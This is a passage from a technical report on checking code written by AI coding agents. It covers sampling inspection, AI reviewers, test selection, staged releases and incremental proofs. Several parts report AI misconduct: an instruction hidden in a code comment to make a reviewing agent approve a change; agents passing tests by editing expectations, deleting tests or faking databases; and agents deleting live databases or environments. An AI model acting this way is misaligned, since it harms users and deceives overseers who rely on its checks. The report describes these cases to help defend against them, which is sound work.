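At a steady fault rate, then, the plan catches no more than a random sample of the same size would. A good risk score catches far more for each change read. The plan's advantage is that it reacts when quality changes, without anyone having to know the fault rate in advance:

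| Faulty changes arriving | Share of changes read | Faulty changes left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.53% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.16% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% |

The last column never goes above about 2.2 percent at any steady rate. A team could combine the two methods by reading all the high-risk changes and applying Dodge's plan to the rest, which would also show what the score misses.

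The plan needs spare capacity, though. The payment company's engineers take more than two days to review 87 changes, and the agents would have to wait or slow down in the meantime. Hryniewicz notes that frequent switching causes organisational problems. In 1951, Dodge and his colleague Torrey proposed a less strict version that returns to full inspection only if a second fault is found soon after the first.

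The 2.2 percent ceiling depends on statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (1959) as a constant probability that an item is defective, with each item independent of the others. Agent edits can easily violate both conditions. The fault rate may jump when a provider updates the model behind the agents or when the agents move to harder work. If reviewers are reading one change in ten at the time, an average of nine faulty changes go through unread before they catch one. Faults may also not be independent, because an agent that misunderstands how the company stores amounts in yen may repeat the mistake in thirty changes in an afternoon.

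Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, but a higher one. With these settings it is (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i) = 9/60, or 15 percent. The share of faulty changes that get through reaches this limit if every change is good while the reviewer reads everything and every change is faulty while they sample. In each cycle, fifty good changes are followed by an average of nine faulty ones that the reviewer misses before finding and fixing one. Critics whom Hryniewicz cites consider such conditions unrealistic, and honest mistakes are unlikely to follow that pattern. But mistakes that come in clusters make the 2.2 percent ceiling unreliable. One variant by Derman and colleagues suits clusters better because an inspector who finds a faulty item in a sample also checks the rest of the group it came from.

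Dodge also assumed that inspectors never miss a fault. Suppose 2 percent of changes are faulty and reviewers miss half of the faults. They then find faults in only 1 percent of the changes they read, so under the plan they read 15.5 percent of the changes instead of 23.4 percent. They catch half of the faults in those, which leaves 1.84 percent of changes faulty.

*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a Bell Labs paper, requires the inspector to classify each unit as defective or not. That makes sense for factory parts, but it is harder to say which of fifty small additions made a function unreadable. Both reviewers of the refund changes read every line and correctly judged each change good, so reading all the changes instead of a tenth would not have prevented the $500 refund.

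## Can AI reviewers take the place of human ones?

An AI reviewer could read all 60 of the payment company's daily pull requests and every file that calls the code they change. If it had also been able to see the other open pull requests, it might have noticed that the concert tool relied on a check another agent was deleting. *The End of Code Review*, a position paper by Martin Monperrus, concludes that companies no longer need people to inspect routine changes. The paper reports no new experiments, but other researchers have tested much of what it relies on.

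### The case for ending human review

Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to passing on knowledge, faster and more cheaply than people. A person usually reviews a diff, while an agent can read whole files, the test suite and the history of each function, then write a fix and run the tests. It can also explain a change to anyone who asks.

One objection is that language models miss faults, and may silently approve a change where an unsure colleague would speak up. Monperrus proposes having several independent agents review each change, merging it only if they all agree, and training the agents to admit uncertainty. Another objection is that only people can judge whether a change fits the system's long-term design. Monperrus replies that reviewers of single diffs rarely do this anyway, and that teams should settle such questions in design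 documents. The paper has a weaker answer to deliberate attacks. Someone could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the change, and Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this.

The paper also argues that people can't go on reviewing what agents write. It cites the growing backlog and warns that reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval provides little assurance. A team could respond by giving people fewer and riskier changes to read, which is roughly what Monperrus proposes. An independent agent would review everything, and people would step in only when the agent is unsure or a change crosses a set risk threshold. People would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must answer. This is less drastic than the paper's title suggests. Meta's RADAR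 already works similarly, letting only low-risk changes skip human review.

If Monperrus is right that it is unstable to have agents write the code and people review all of it, human review of agents' work should be fading. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that it had become more common in public GitHub projects. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 toward the rate for human-written ones, about 14 percent, by early 2026. Amplifying's later and smaller sample put the share at 44 percent. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their trends reverse depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, so the prediction remains unsettled.

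The proposal works only if the reviewing agent catches most faults, recognizes when it can't review a change reliably, and makes different mistakes from the agent that wrote the code.

### How many faults get past an AI reviewer?

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models in November 2026 as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework. Every patch had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the results classified 55 as wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

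| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Suppose 10 of the payment company's 60 daily changes are faulty, about the share that the stricter tests found among Django patches. At medium effort, its default, Opus would reject about five of the faulty changes and about three of the 50 sound ones, for less than six dollars a day. The other 52 would merge, and about 9 percent of those would be faulty, compared with 17 percent if nobody reviewed anything. Monperrus is clearly right about the price, but a reviewer like this leaves a lot of faults in when it is the only check before merging.

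The true miss rate may be lower, because some of the misses may have been reasonable approvals. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, an AI model that checked the labels judged that the original request did not require the behaviour covered by the failing test. On the other hand, Opus remembered many of Django's official fixes from its training, which it could not do for a private codebase. It is unclear whether this helped. Opus accepted 71 percent of wrong patches in reviews that drew on these memories and 46 percent in the others, but the patches may have differed in difficulty.

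Rejections of correct patches were fairly rare. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code to be wrong, but those models checked the code against a written description, without tests.

The results give little reason to expect an AI reviewer to call in a person when it should. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed. Comparing repeated reviews is a simple way to detect doubt, but it would have flagged none of these patches. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches with no recorded thinking, and six of those approvals were wrong.

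*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) traced 174 defects in real Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave those pull requests to AI reviewers. The best systems, built on the older GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, pointed out about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8 percent, although AI judges rated 78 percent of its comments useful. A team that chose a reviewer by how sensible its comments sounded would have badly overrated Gemini Code Assist.

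Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers instead of deciding what merges. But all 174 defects had already got past whatever human review the projects had, so those reviewers would have scored zero on this test. An AI reviewer that finds a third of the defects people miss is well worth adding. Whether it could replace human reviewers depends on how well it finds the defects they do catch, and the benchmark leaves those out.

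Neither experiment had people review the same changes as the AI. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (May 2026) lists comparisons of human-only, AI-only and mixed review among the evaluations the field needs. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a hurried engineer would accept fewer than 45 percent of wrong patches.

### What developers do with the comments

Field studies measure how developers respond to AI reviewers, but not how many faults those reviewers miss. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code changes that AI agents suggested and 56.5 percent of those that people suggested. However, the agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers adopted about as many from agents (14,600) as from people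 (14,500). Developers also had to read and dismiss about 73,000 other suggestions from the agents. The agents' adopted suggestions tended to add more code and complexity than people's did.

Other studies give very different figures because they count different things. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, looked at the comments from CodeRabbit's reviewer that developers replied to. Developers accepted 36.4 percent of these and rejected 56.3 percent, often because the comment was wrong, redundant or out of scope. But they replied to only about 9 percent of all comments, and they may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

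*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that 73 percent of Copilot's review comments were marked as resolved, compared with 67 percent of Cursor's and 55 percent of Codex's. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, so these figures probably overstate how useful the comments were. When developers explained why they had left a comment unresolved, their most common objection was that the code was that way on purpose. A human reviewer who knew the project might not have made those comments.

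The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), also looks at speed. It followed 207 projects through 1.02 million pull requests as they adopted AI reviewers. Agents often sped up decisions, but no mix of people and AI consistently beat people alone on both speed and quality. The study measures quality by warning signs in the review process instead of by faults. One sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that a team switches on for every change triggers this sign automatically, so the sign is weak evidence that reviewing got worse.

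### When author and reviewer miss the same things

Suppose an agent checks its own work and misses 10 of its 100 faults. A reviewer that also misses 10 percent, independently of the author, will miss one of those ten, so 1 percent of the faults get through. If the reviewer tends to overlook what the author overlooked and misses half of the ten, 5 percent get through. In general:

share of faults that get through = share the author misses × share of those that the reviewer also misses

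Testing the reviewer on its own would not reveal the difference. If the author catches 90 of 100 faults, a reviewer that misses five of those 90 and five of the remaining ten still finds 90 percent of all faults.

The AI product that writes code often reviews it too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review, and in 84 percent of them the product that wrote the pull request was also a reviewer. Nearly half of the respondents to LeadDev's survey said that the agents that write their code also review it. One product can run several models, so the model reviewing the code isn't always the one that wrote it.

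*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) provides data for estimating how much two models' failures overlap. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems, and then each reviewed and revised both sets of programs without running them. GPT-5.5 had failed 33 problems and Opus 10. If their failures were independent, each model should have left about three of the other's faulty programs unrepaired (33 × 10 / 116 ≈ 2.8), but each left seven. The numbers are small, and some of the overlap probably comes from problems that are hard for any model, though those faults still go unrepaired.

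A different reviewer did help GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own 33 faulty programs, it left 12 unrepaired, while Opus left seven of them unrepaired. But Opus was also the stronger programmer, and when GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it repaired three and broke 13 that had worked.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had the same difficulty telling whether a second reviewer helps because it is a different model or because it is a better one. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces together found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent, but this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song also lacks the raw output of the same-model reviews, so the comparison needs repeating.

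Models share mistakes outside code too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

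Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Monperrus's rule that all reviewers must agree catches more faulty changes than a majority vote would, because one reviewer that spots the fault can stop the change. If three independent reviewers each accept 45 percent of faulty changes, the panel accepts 9 percent. That figure is higher when reviewers miss the same faults. The rule also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently rejects 6 percent of sound changes, the panel rejects 17 percent.

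A panel also loses value if its members copy one another. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a worker agent, a verifier and a director handled a task in turn. The later agents could see the earlier ones' conclusions and only confirmed them. That is one pilot, but it takes little effort to hide the other verdicts from each reviewer until it has given its own.

Reviewers can't detect some faults unless they know the rule being broken. In experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers from several model families checked five functions that each broke a convention. One function divided insurance premiums by a fixed 365 days, where the convention calls for the actual number. The reviewers found anywhere from none to all of the faults, depending on how obscure the convention was. Changing the model won't reliably fix this, but writing the rule down might.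 The payment company's reviewer, for example, needs to know that a refund must never exceed the original charge, even if that rule appears nowhere in the code.

### What people lose when they stop reading

Agarwal and colleagues also studied what reviewers gain from doing reviews. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used language models to label a sample of 3,100, and built a theory of 26 factors and the links between them. Practitioners disagreed about whether fully automated review improves quality and security. Many feared *comprehension debt*, a growing gap between what the code does and what its team understands. One likened their reviews to tasting a dish rather than reviewing the recipe.

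According to this theory, engineers who stop reading changes carefully learn less about the codebase, so they find it harder to debug and their later reviews catch less. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of opinions, some from vendors and enthusiastic early adopters, and Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as something to test.

In their study of review conversations, Zhong and colleagues classified 31 percent of people's comments on human-written code, and 17 percent of their comments on agent-written code, as attempts to understand the change. Over 95 percent of the agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. AI reviewers therefore leave out much of the conversation through which people learn. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that their teams understand less, since engineers may learn in other ways.

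Monperrus suggests explanations on demand, pair programming and mentoring. Explanations on demand help people who know what to ask, but an engineer called at 3 a.m. because refunds are failing may not know which of last week's 300 changes to ask about.

Accountability would be a problem even if AI reviewers were excellent. Monperrus accepts that automated approval leaves an accountability gap when a change causes harm, which is one reason to keep human approval for regulated code. But human approval provides little accountability if the approver never read the change. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample thought reviewers paid more attention when their team refused to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, though this too is only opinion.

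The payment company could put one engineer in charge of the refund code, with the power to block agents' changes and the duty to explain failures. That engineer wouldn't have to read every line, but would have to read enough to know when to block a change.

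## What do automated tests and staged releases catch?

The engineer in charge of the refund code can leave much of the checking to the CI/CD pipeline, which runs the same checks on every change, however many arrive in a day. But each step catches only certain kinds of fault.

Suppose an agent rewrites the six lines that convert refunds into other currencies. The service stores every amount in the currency's smallest unit, which is the cent for dollars but the yen itself for Japanese currency. The new code divides every amount by 100, including yen, so a customer due ¥5,000 gets ¥50.

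The pipeline starts with the build, which turns the code into a program that can run. The build fails if the code calls a function that doesn't exist or, in many languages, supplies text where a function needs a number. The agent's code has neither problem. Static checks then examine the code without running it, looking for known bad patterns such as a password left in the code. They cover every line, including lines that no test reaches, but they find only mistakes that somebody has described in advance. Dividing by 100 is usually harmless, so they are unlikely to flag it. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They would catch the agent's mistake if one of them refunded ¥5,000, but not if they all used dollars, however many there were.

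### Choosing which tests to run

If Stripe ran all of its three million tests on each of its 1,300 weekly agent pull requests, it would need almost four billion test runs a week. Large companies therefore run only some tests on each change.

The cautious method is to run every test that a change could affect. The build system records which files use which others, so when the refund function changes, it can select every test that uses that function directly or through other code. This method misses connections that the build system doesn't record, such as a database shared by two services. It also rules out few tests when a change touches a file that nearly everything uses. Google reported in 2017 that it could no longer test each change individually, even with enormous resources. Very few of its tests ever failed, and those that did were generally only a few dependencies away from the changed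 code.

In 2018 Facebook described a model, trained on past changes and their test results, that predicts which tests a new change will fail. Using it halved the cost of testing while still catching over 95 percent of individual test failures and over 99.9 percent of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often fails several tests, and the developer needs to see only one failure. If the model skips each failing test 5 percent of the time, independently, a change that fails two tests goes undetected only 0.25 percent of the time. Both figures count only faults that some existing test would have caught, so they would leave out the yen mistake if no test covered yen.

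Later work tries to select tests better with less information. *FastLane*, an earlier system described in *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025), groups tests that often fail together and runs one from each group. A test's past failure rate is a good guide by itself, but *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) points out that it can't identify tests that newly fail. A test that an agent wrote yesterday has no failure history. The 2026 paper also uses features of the current change, and leaves out data about individual developers because of privacy and works council rules. A team can measure what its own selection misses by running every test on a random sample of changes.

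### Tests written for a single change

Most tests were written before the change they check. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes *hardening tests*, which guard against future mistakes, from *catching tests*, which target one proposed change. A catching test is useful if it fails, because the failure may reveal a fault before anyone merges the code.

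Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that writes catching tests overnight for changes that look risky. Its more successful version works in four steps:

1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary, and lists ways that an attempt at it could go wrong.
2. For each risk, the system makes a *mutant*, a copy of the old code with that mistake added.
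3. It writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant.
4. It runs the test on the proposed change.

For the currency change, one risk might be that the code treats the yen like the dollar. The resulting test would pass on the old code, which refunds ¥5,000, and fail on the new code, which refunds ¥50. A simpler version skips the risks and treats the proposed change itself as the mutant. Becker and colleagues compared both with two of Meta's existing test generators, which write tests without seeing the change:

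| How the system wrote the tests | Tests that failed on the change | Changes with at least one failing test |
|---|---|---|
| Any test that passes on the old code | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| From mutants, without seeing the change | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Treating the change as the mutant | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| From the purpose and risks of the change | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Most of these failures were false alarms. A test based on the old behaviour also fails when an engineer changes that behaviour on purpose, and some generated tests were wrong. Meta filtered the failures with fixed rules and a panel of language models. One rule marks a failure as suspicious when a change that should only tidy the code alters what the code does. The panel cut the work of human checkers by about 70 percent.

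The team then asked 41 engineers whether a particular change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a real fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures. With so few cases, the true share of such messages that identify a real fault could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 percent, and the team had picked the most promising failures to ask about. Still, an engineer could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, so preventing four serious failures took very little effort. The trial doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many of the other changes were faulty.

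### Tests that the agent can edit

When a test fails, an agent can correct the code, but it can also change the result that the test expects or delete the test. The pipeline reports success in all three cases. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026), a developer's essay, gives less obvious examples. An agent can get a slow database query through the tests by replacing the database with a fake one. If it writes both the code and the tests, it can put the same wrong assumption into both. For example, an agent that assumes the yen has cents would write a test that expects the same wrong amount that its code produces.

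Tests have to change when requirements do, so locking all of them isn't practical. The payment company could lock a small set covering rules that rarely change, such as that a refund never exceeds the original charge. Only people could edit those tests or the pipeline settings that determine whether they run. For the rest, the pipeline could run the previous version's tests on the new code, even if the agent has altered or deleted them, and send any failures to a person. That would have flagged the cleanup in the earlier refund example, which removed a check and deleted its test.

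The company could also hide some tests. An agent that can't see a test can't write code that works only for the tested inputs, although it may still learn a lot from seeing which attempts pass. Stripe limits how much an agent can learn this way by allowing only one more attempt after a failure. Tests like Meta's are harder for the code's author to influence, because a separate system derives them from the old code. But a language model also writes those tests, and it might make the same mistake about the yen.

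### Testing changes together

A *merge queue* finds changes that clash by putting approved changes in order and testing each one together with everything ahead of it. If changes A, B and C are waiting, the queue tests the main copy with A, then with A and B, then with all three. If the second test fails, the queue removes B and tests C again with only A ahead of it. The main copy therefore contains only combinations that passed.

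Busy teams save time by testing changes in batches. If a batch of 128 changes passes, one run has replaced 128. If it fails because of a single faulty change, the queue can find that change by repeatedly halving the batch. It first tests 64 of the changes without the others, which shows which half contains the fault. Each further run halves the remaining candidates, so seven runs after the failed one are enough.

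If there are two separate faults, the search finds one, and the queue has to test the remaining changes again. If changes 20 and 90 fail only in combination, the search ends at 90, where the combination first appears, even if 20 is the one that needs fixing. *Flaky* tests, which sometimes fail when nothing is wrong with the code, can also mislead the search. If 2 percent of runs fail falsely, a search with seven runs can give the wrong result up to 13 percent of the time.

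Large batches also fail more often. If 1 percent of changes are faulty, a batch of 128 passes 28 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a batch of 16.

### Releasing to a few users first

A *staged release* is meant to limit the damage from faults that earlier steps in the pipeline miss. The team gives the new version to a small share of users, compares measurements such as error rates with those for the old version, and widens the release only if they stay normal. With automatic *rollback*, the system returns everyone to the old version when a measurement crosses a set limit. According to ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things*, Spotify releases its app to 1 percent of users on Tuesday and to everyone on Wednesday if nothing alarming appears.

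Suppose the payment service handles a million requests a day and a fault in a new version harms 1 request in 1,000. At 1 percent of traffic, the new version handles about 417 requests an hour. If the team notices the fault after an hour, it will have harmed 0.42 requests on average. It would have harmed about 42 if the team had released the version to everyone.

The assumption that the team notices within an hour is generous, though. With an average of 0.42, there is a 66 percent chance that the fault harms nobody in that hour, which would leave nothing to notice. A more realistic estimate is

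average harm = k + r × t

where k is the number of harmed requests it takes to trigger the alarm, r is the number harmed per hour at the current stage, and t is the time in hours from alarm to rollback. Suppose the alarm needs five failures and the rollback takes an hour. At 1 percent of traffic, the alarm takes 12 hours on average, and the fault harms between five and six requests. With a full release it takes about seven minutes, but the fault harms 47.

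A small stage therefore reduces harm but takes time, which is scarce when agents make many changes. If the company tested each of its 60 daily changes at 1 percent for 12 hours, about 30 would be in testing at any moment, and if the error rate rose, engineers would have to work out which one was responsible. If it bundled the changes into one release, a rollback would also remove the good ones.

### Slow, silent and irreversible harm

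The yen mistake would not trigger the alarm, because the request succeeds, the customer gets money, and the service records no error. On Spotify's schedule, if yen refunds make up 1 request in 1,000, the fault would affect ten customers on the first day and a thousand each day after that. If the first complaints reached an engineer after a week, about 6,000 customers would have received a hundredth of their refund.

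In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer describes how Spotify's system could fail to process a media file without alerting anyone, so hours could pass before people noticed that the file hadn't been published. Spotify now monitors the process from end to end. The payment company could do something similar by comparing each refund with the original charge every night.

Singer also reports that individual releases of Spotify's app can look healthy while small regressions build up. A release that slows the service by 0.5 percent would pass a check that allows a 1 percent slowdown, but thirty such releases would make the service 16 percent slower. As with code quality, a comparison with a much older version would reveal the slowdown.

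Rollback also can't undo everything a faulty version did. It restores the old code but can't recover a payment to the wrong person or make leaked data secret again. Hall recounts that in 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted data from a customer's live database. Replit restored the data and has since separated development databases from live ones by default. Prevention matters more for actions that rollback can't undo, such as denying agents access to live data or requiring a second authorisation.

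### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update for Windows computers without staging it. The update was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got past the company's tests. CrowdStrike's program on each computer reads files that describe suspicious behaviour. In February 2024, the company added a new kind of description with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to match against them. This did no harm at first because every description had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there, so they missed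 the fault. The July update was the first to require a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. A separate validator had checked the file, but on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 values.

Several earlier updates of the same kind had worked, but none had used the 21st field, so their success didn't show whether that field would work. Microsoft's certification tests didn't cover the file either, because CrowdStrike puts each new version of its program through them with the description files current at the time, and it released this file later.

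These files can crash a computer too, although CrowdStrike calls them configuration data rather than code. The payment company has similar files, such as its fee tables and the instructions for its language model, and they need the same staged release as its code.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed. That would still have been serious, but the crashes were immediate and obvious, so the company could have stopped the release there. It now releases such updates to larger and larger groups, waiting after each one, and lets customers choose when to receive them. Its build tools also check the number of fields, so an update with the same mismatch would now fail at the first step of the pipeline.

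CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed. By July 29, ten days later, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

### Delivery speed and stability

Surveys by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, suggest that AI has made software delivery faster but less stable for many teams. In 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower delivery throughput and 7.2 percent lower stability. In the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. DORA changed its measures between the two surveys, which may explain some of the improvement in throughput.

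Google Cloud's explanation is that faster development exposes weaknesses later in the process, such as poor automated testing. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. DORA compared people with similar traits, environments and processes, but teams under pressure may both use more AI and break more things for reasons the survey didn't measure. RedMonk notes that respondents who used more AI also reported better code quality. DORA's stability measures include the share of releases that fail, so releasing more often at the same quality wouldn't by itself lower stability.

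More recent data suggest that pipelines are catching up. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells automated testing, analysed 22 million pipeline runs from August 2026. The share of successful runs on the main copy of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were repairing failures sooner. However, these runs show only what the tests caught, so they provide little evidence about faults that reached users.

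It is hard to tell how many outages AI-written code has caused. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which four in five organisations said they had experienced one. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption after engineers let its AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes and the tool chose to delete and recreate the environment. But Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

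In March, Fortune relayed another Financial Times report, about outages in Amazon's online store, which cited internal documents mentioning "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that none of the outages involved AI-written code. In one, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has a commercial reason to defend its tools, but by its own account its systems let one mistake spread further than it should have.

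Spotify has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most with no human involved, according to its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. Singer reports that one of the company's automated upgrades to a software component passed every check this year and then failed in use, though he doesn't say whether AI wrote it. In response, Spotify strengthened its safeguards, expanded its capacity to roll back changes, and scheduled automated changes for the working hours of the teams that own the affected code.

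## When does a proof survive a change to the thing it was proved about?

A test of the refund code covers only the amounts somebody chose to try, while a proof can cover every possible amount. A proof is a chain of logical steps from the code to a stated property, such as "A refund never exceeds the original charge", and a program called a proof checker can confirm each step. But the proof covers only one version of the code, so it may no longer apply after an agent makes an edit. *Incremental verification* means re-checking only what a change could have affected and reusing earlier results for the rest.

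### A proof in three parts

Suppose the payment company handles refunds with three functions. Each has a *contract*, which states what the function needs from its callers and what it guarantees in return.

| Function | What it does | What it guarantees, for any charge of zero or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Works out the fee that the company keeps, 3 percent of the charge | The fee is between zero and the charge |
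| Balance | Subtracts the fee from the charge | The balance is between zero and the charge |
| Payout | Pays the requested amount or the balance, whichever is smaller | The payment is no more than the charge |

The company cares about the last guarantee, and its proof has one step for each function:

1. Three percent of a charge is between zero and the charge.
2. If the fee is between zero and the charge, so is the charge minus the fee.
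3. The smaller of two amounts is no more than the balance, which is no more than the charge.

Step 2 uses the guarantee about the fee but not the figure of 3 percent. So if an agent changes the fee to 30 cents plus 2 percent, the checker has to redo only step 1. That step fails, because the fee on a 20-cent charge would be 30.4 cents. If the agent then caps the fee at the amount of the charge, step 1 succeeds, and steps 2 and 3 still hold without being rechecked.

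A change to a contract spreads further. Suppose the company wants to reward loyal customers with a negative fee. Fee can then no longer guarantee a result of at least zero, so the checker has to redo step 2, which now fails because subtracting a negative fee gives more than the charge. In general, when a function's contract changes, the checker has to re-check the functions that call it. It continues to a caller's own callers only if that caller's contract also has to change.

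Contracts could also have prevented the $500 refund for a $50 concert ticket, which happened because one agent removed a check that another agent's tool relied on. Without the check, the refund function is safe only if its callers never request too much, so its contract must include that condition. The checker must then prove that every caller meets it. The concert tool takes amounts straight from a spreadsheet, so its proof would fail as soon as the checker ran on the combined code. Neither reviewer would have needed to know about the other change.

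### Analysing only what changed

Few companies write contracts for all their functions. Infer, a tool that Facebook (now Meta) uses to find faults without running the code, works out approximate contracts automatically. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, it summarises what each function needs and returns, and uses that summary wherever other code calls the function. In the encryption library OpenSSL, Infer found code that used a result that might not exist. The missing value came from several calls further down, and the explanation of the fault had 61 steps.

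Because of the summaries, Infer doesn't have to reanalyze all the other functions when one is edited. It took about 15 minutes on an average diff, but could take more than an hour on a whole app.

Facebook first ran Infer every night on its whole Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported problems to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When Infer began commenting on diffs during code review, developers fixed over 70 percent of the problems it reported, although the analysis and its false alarm rate were the same. Developers explained that during review they already had the code in mind, and that the problem was usually in their own change. This was not a controlled experiment, since the nightly reports included old problems and the later ones mostly concerned new code, but that difference is part of the developers' explanation.

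Infer's reports are weaker than proofs. Its developers accept some missed faults to keep false alarms down, and when they built an analysis for parallel code, they gave up on proving the code free of conflicts. A run with no warnings may not have covered the change at all. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), a study of how well such tools cope with a decade of changes to C and C++ code, distinguishes between Infer runs that recorded some source files and runs that recorded the changed files. A pipeline should confirm that Infer recorded the changed files before it counts the absence of warnings as a pass.

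### Proving that two versions agree

Regression verification tries to prove that the new version of a program behaves like the old one, without asking whether either is correct. Godlin and Strichman's *Regression verification* gives three reasons why this can be easier than proving correctness. Nobody has to specify what the program should do. The problem divides naturally into smaller ones, since most functions have a counterpart in the other version. And for loops, which are often the hard part of a proof, the fact to prove is known in advance, namely that the two versions hold the same values after each pass.

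A new version that is proved equivalent to the old one has all the same faults. Requiring strict equivalence also rejects repairs. Suppose the mistake that pays customers a hundredth of their yen refunds is already live, and an agent submits a fix. The two versions are not equivalent, because the fix is meant to change yen refunds.

*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses *conditional equivalence*, which requires the versions to agree only where the old one already had a chosen property. If the property is "The refund is in the right unit", every dollar refund would have to stay the same, but yen refunds could change. Someone still has to state the property, which is a small part of the specification work.

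The tool replaces the old version of the changed function with a contract. A language model proposes the contract, and a verifier accepts it only if the old code satisfies it, so a bad guess can't lead to a false proof. The contract needs to cover only what the calling code uses. In one example, a fix corrects the height of a box, but the caller reads only the width, so a contract about the width is enough to show that the fix doesn't affect the caller.

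Charalambous and colleagues tried the tool on 272 pairs of C programs. It reached a verdict on 70 pairs without contracts and on 105 with contracts from Claude Opus 4.8. It never declared two different programs equivalent. But of the 35 extra verdicts, nine correctly reported a difference and 26 were false alarms, so the contracts added no new proofs of equivalence. The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions finish, so a change that makes some refunds hang could pass.

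### Proofs that run on every change

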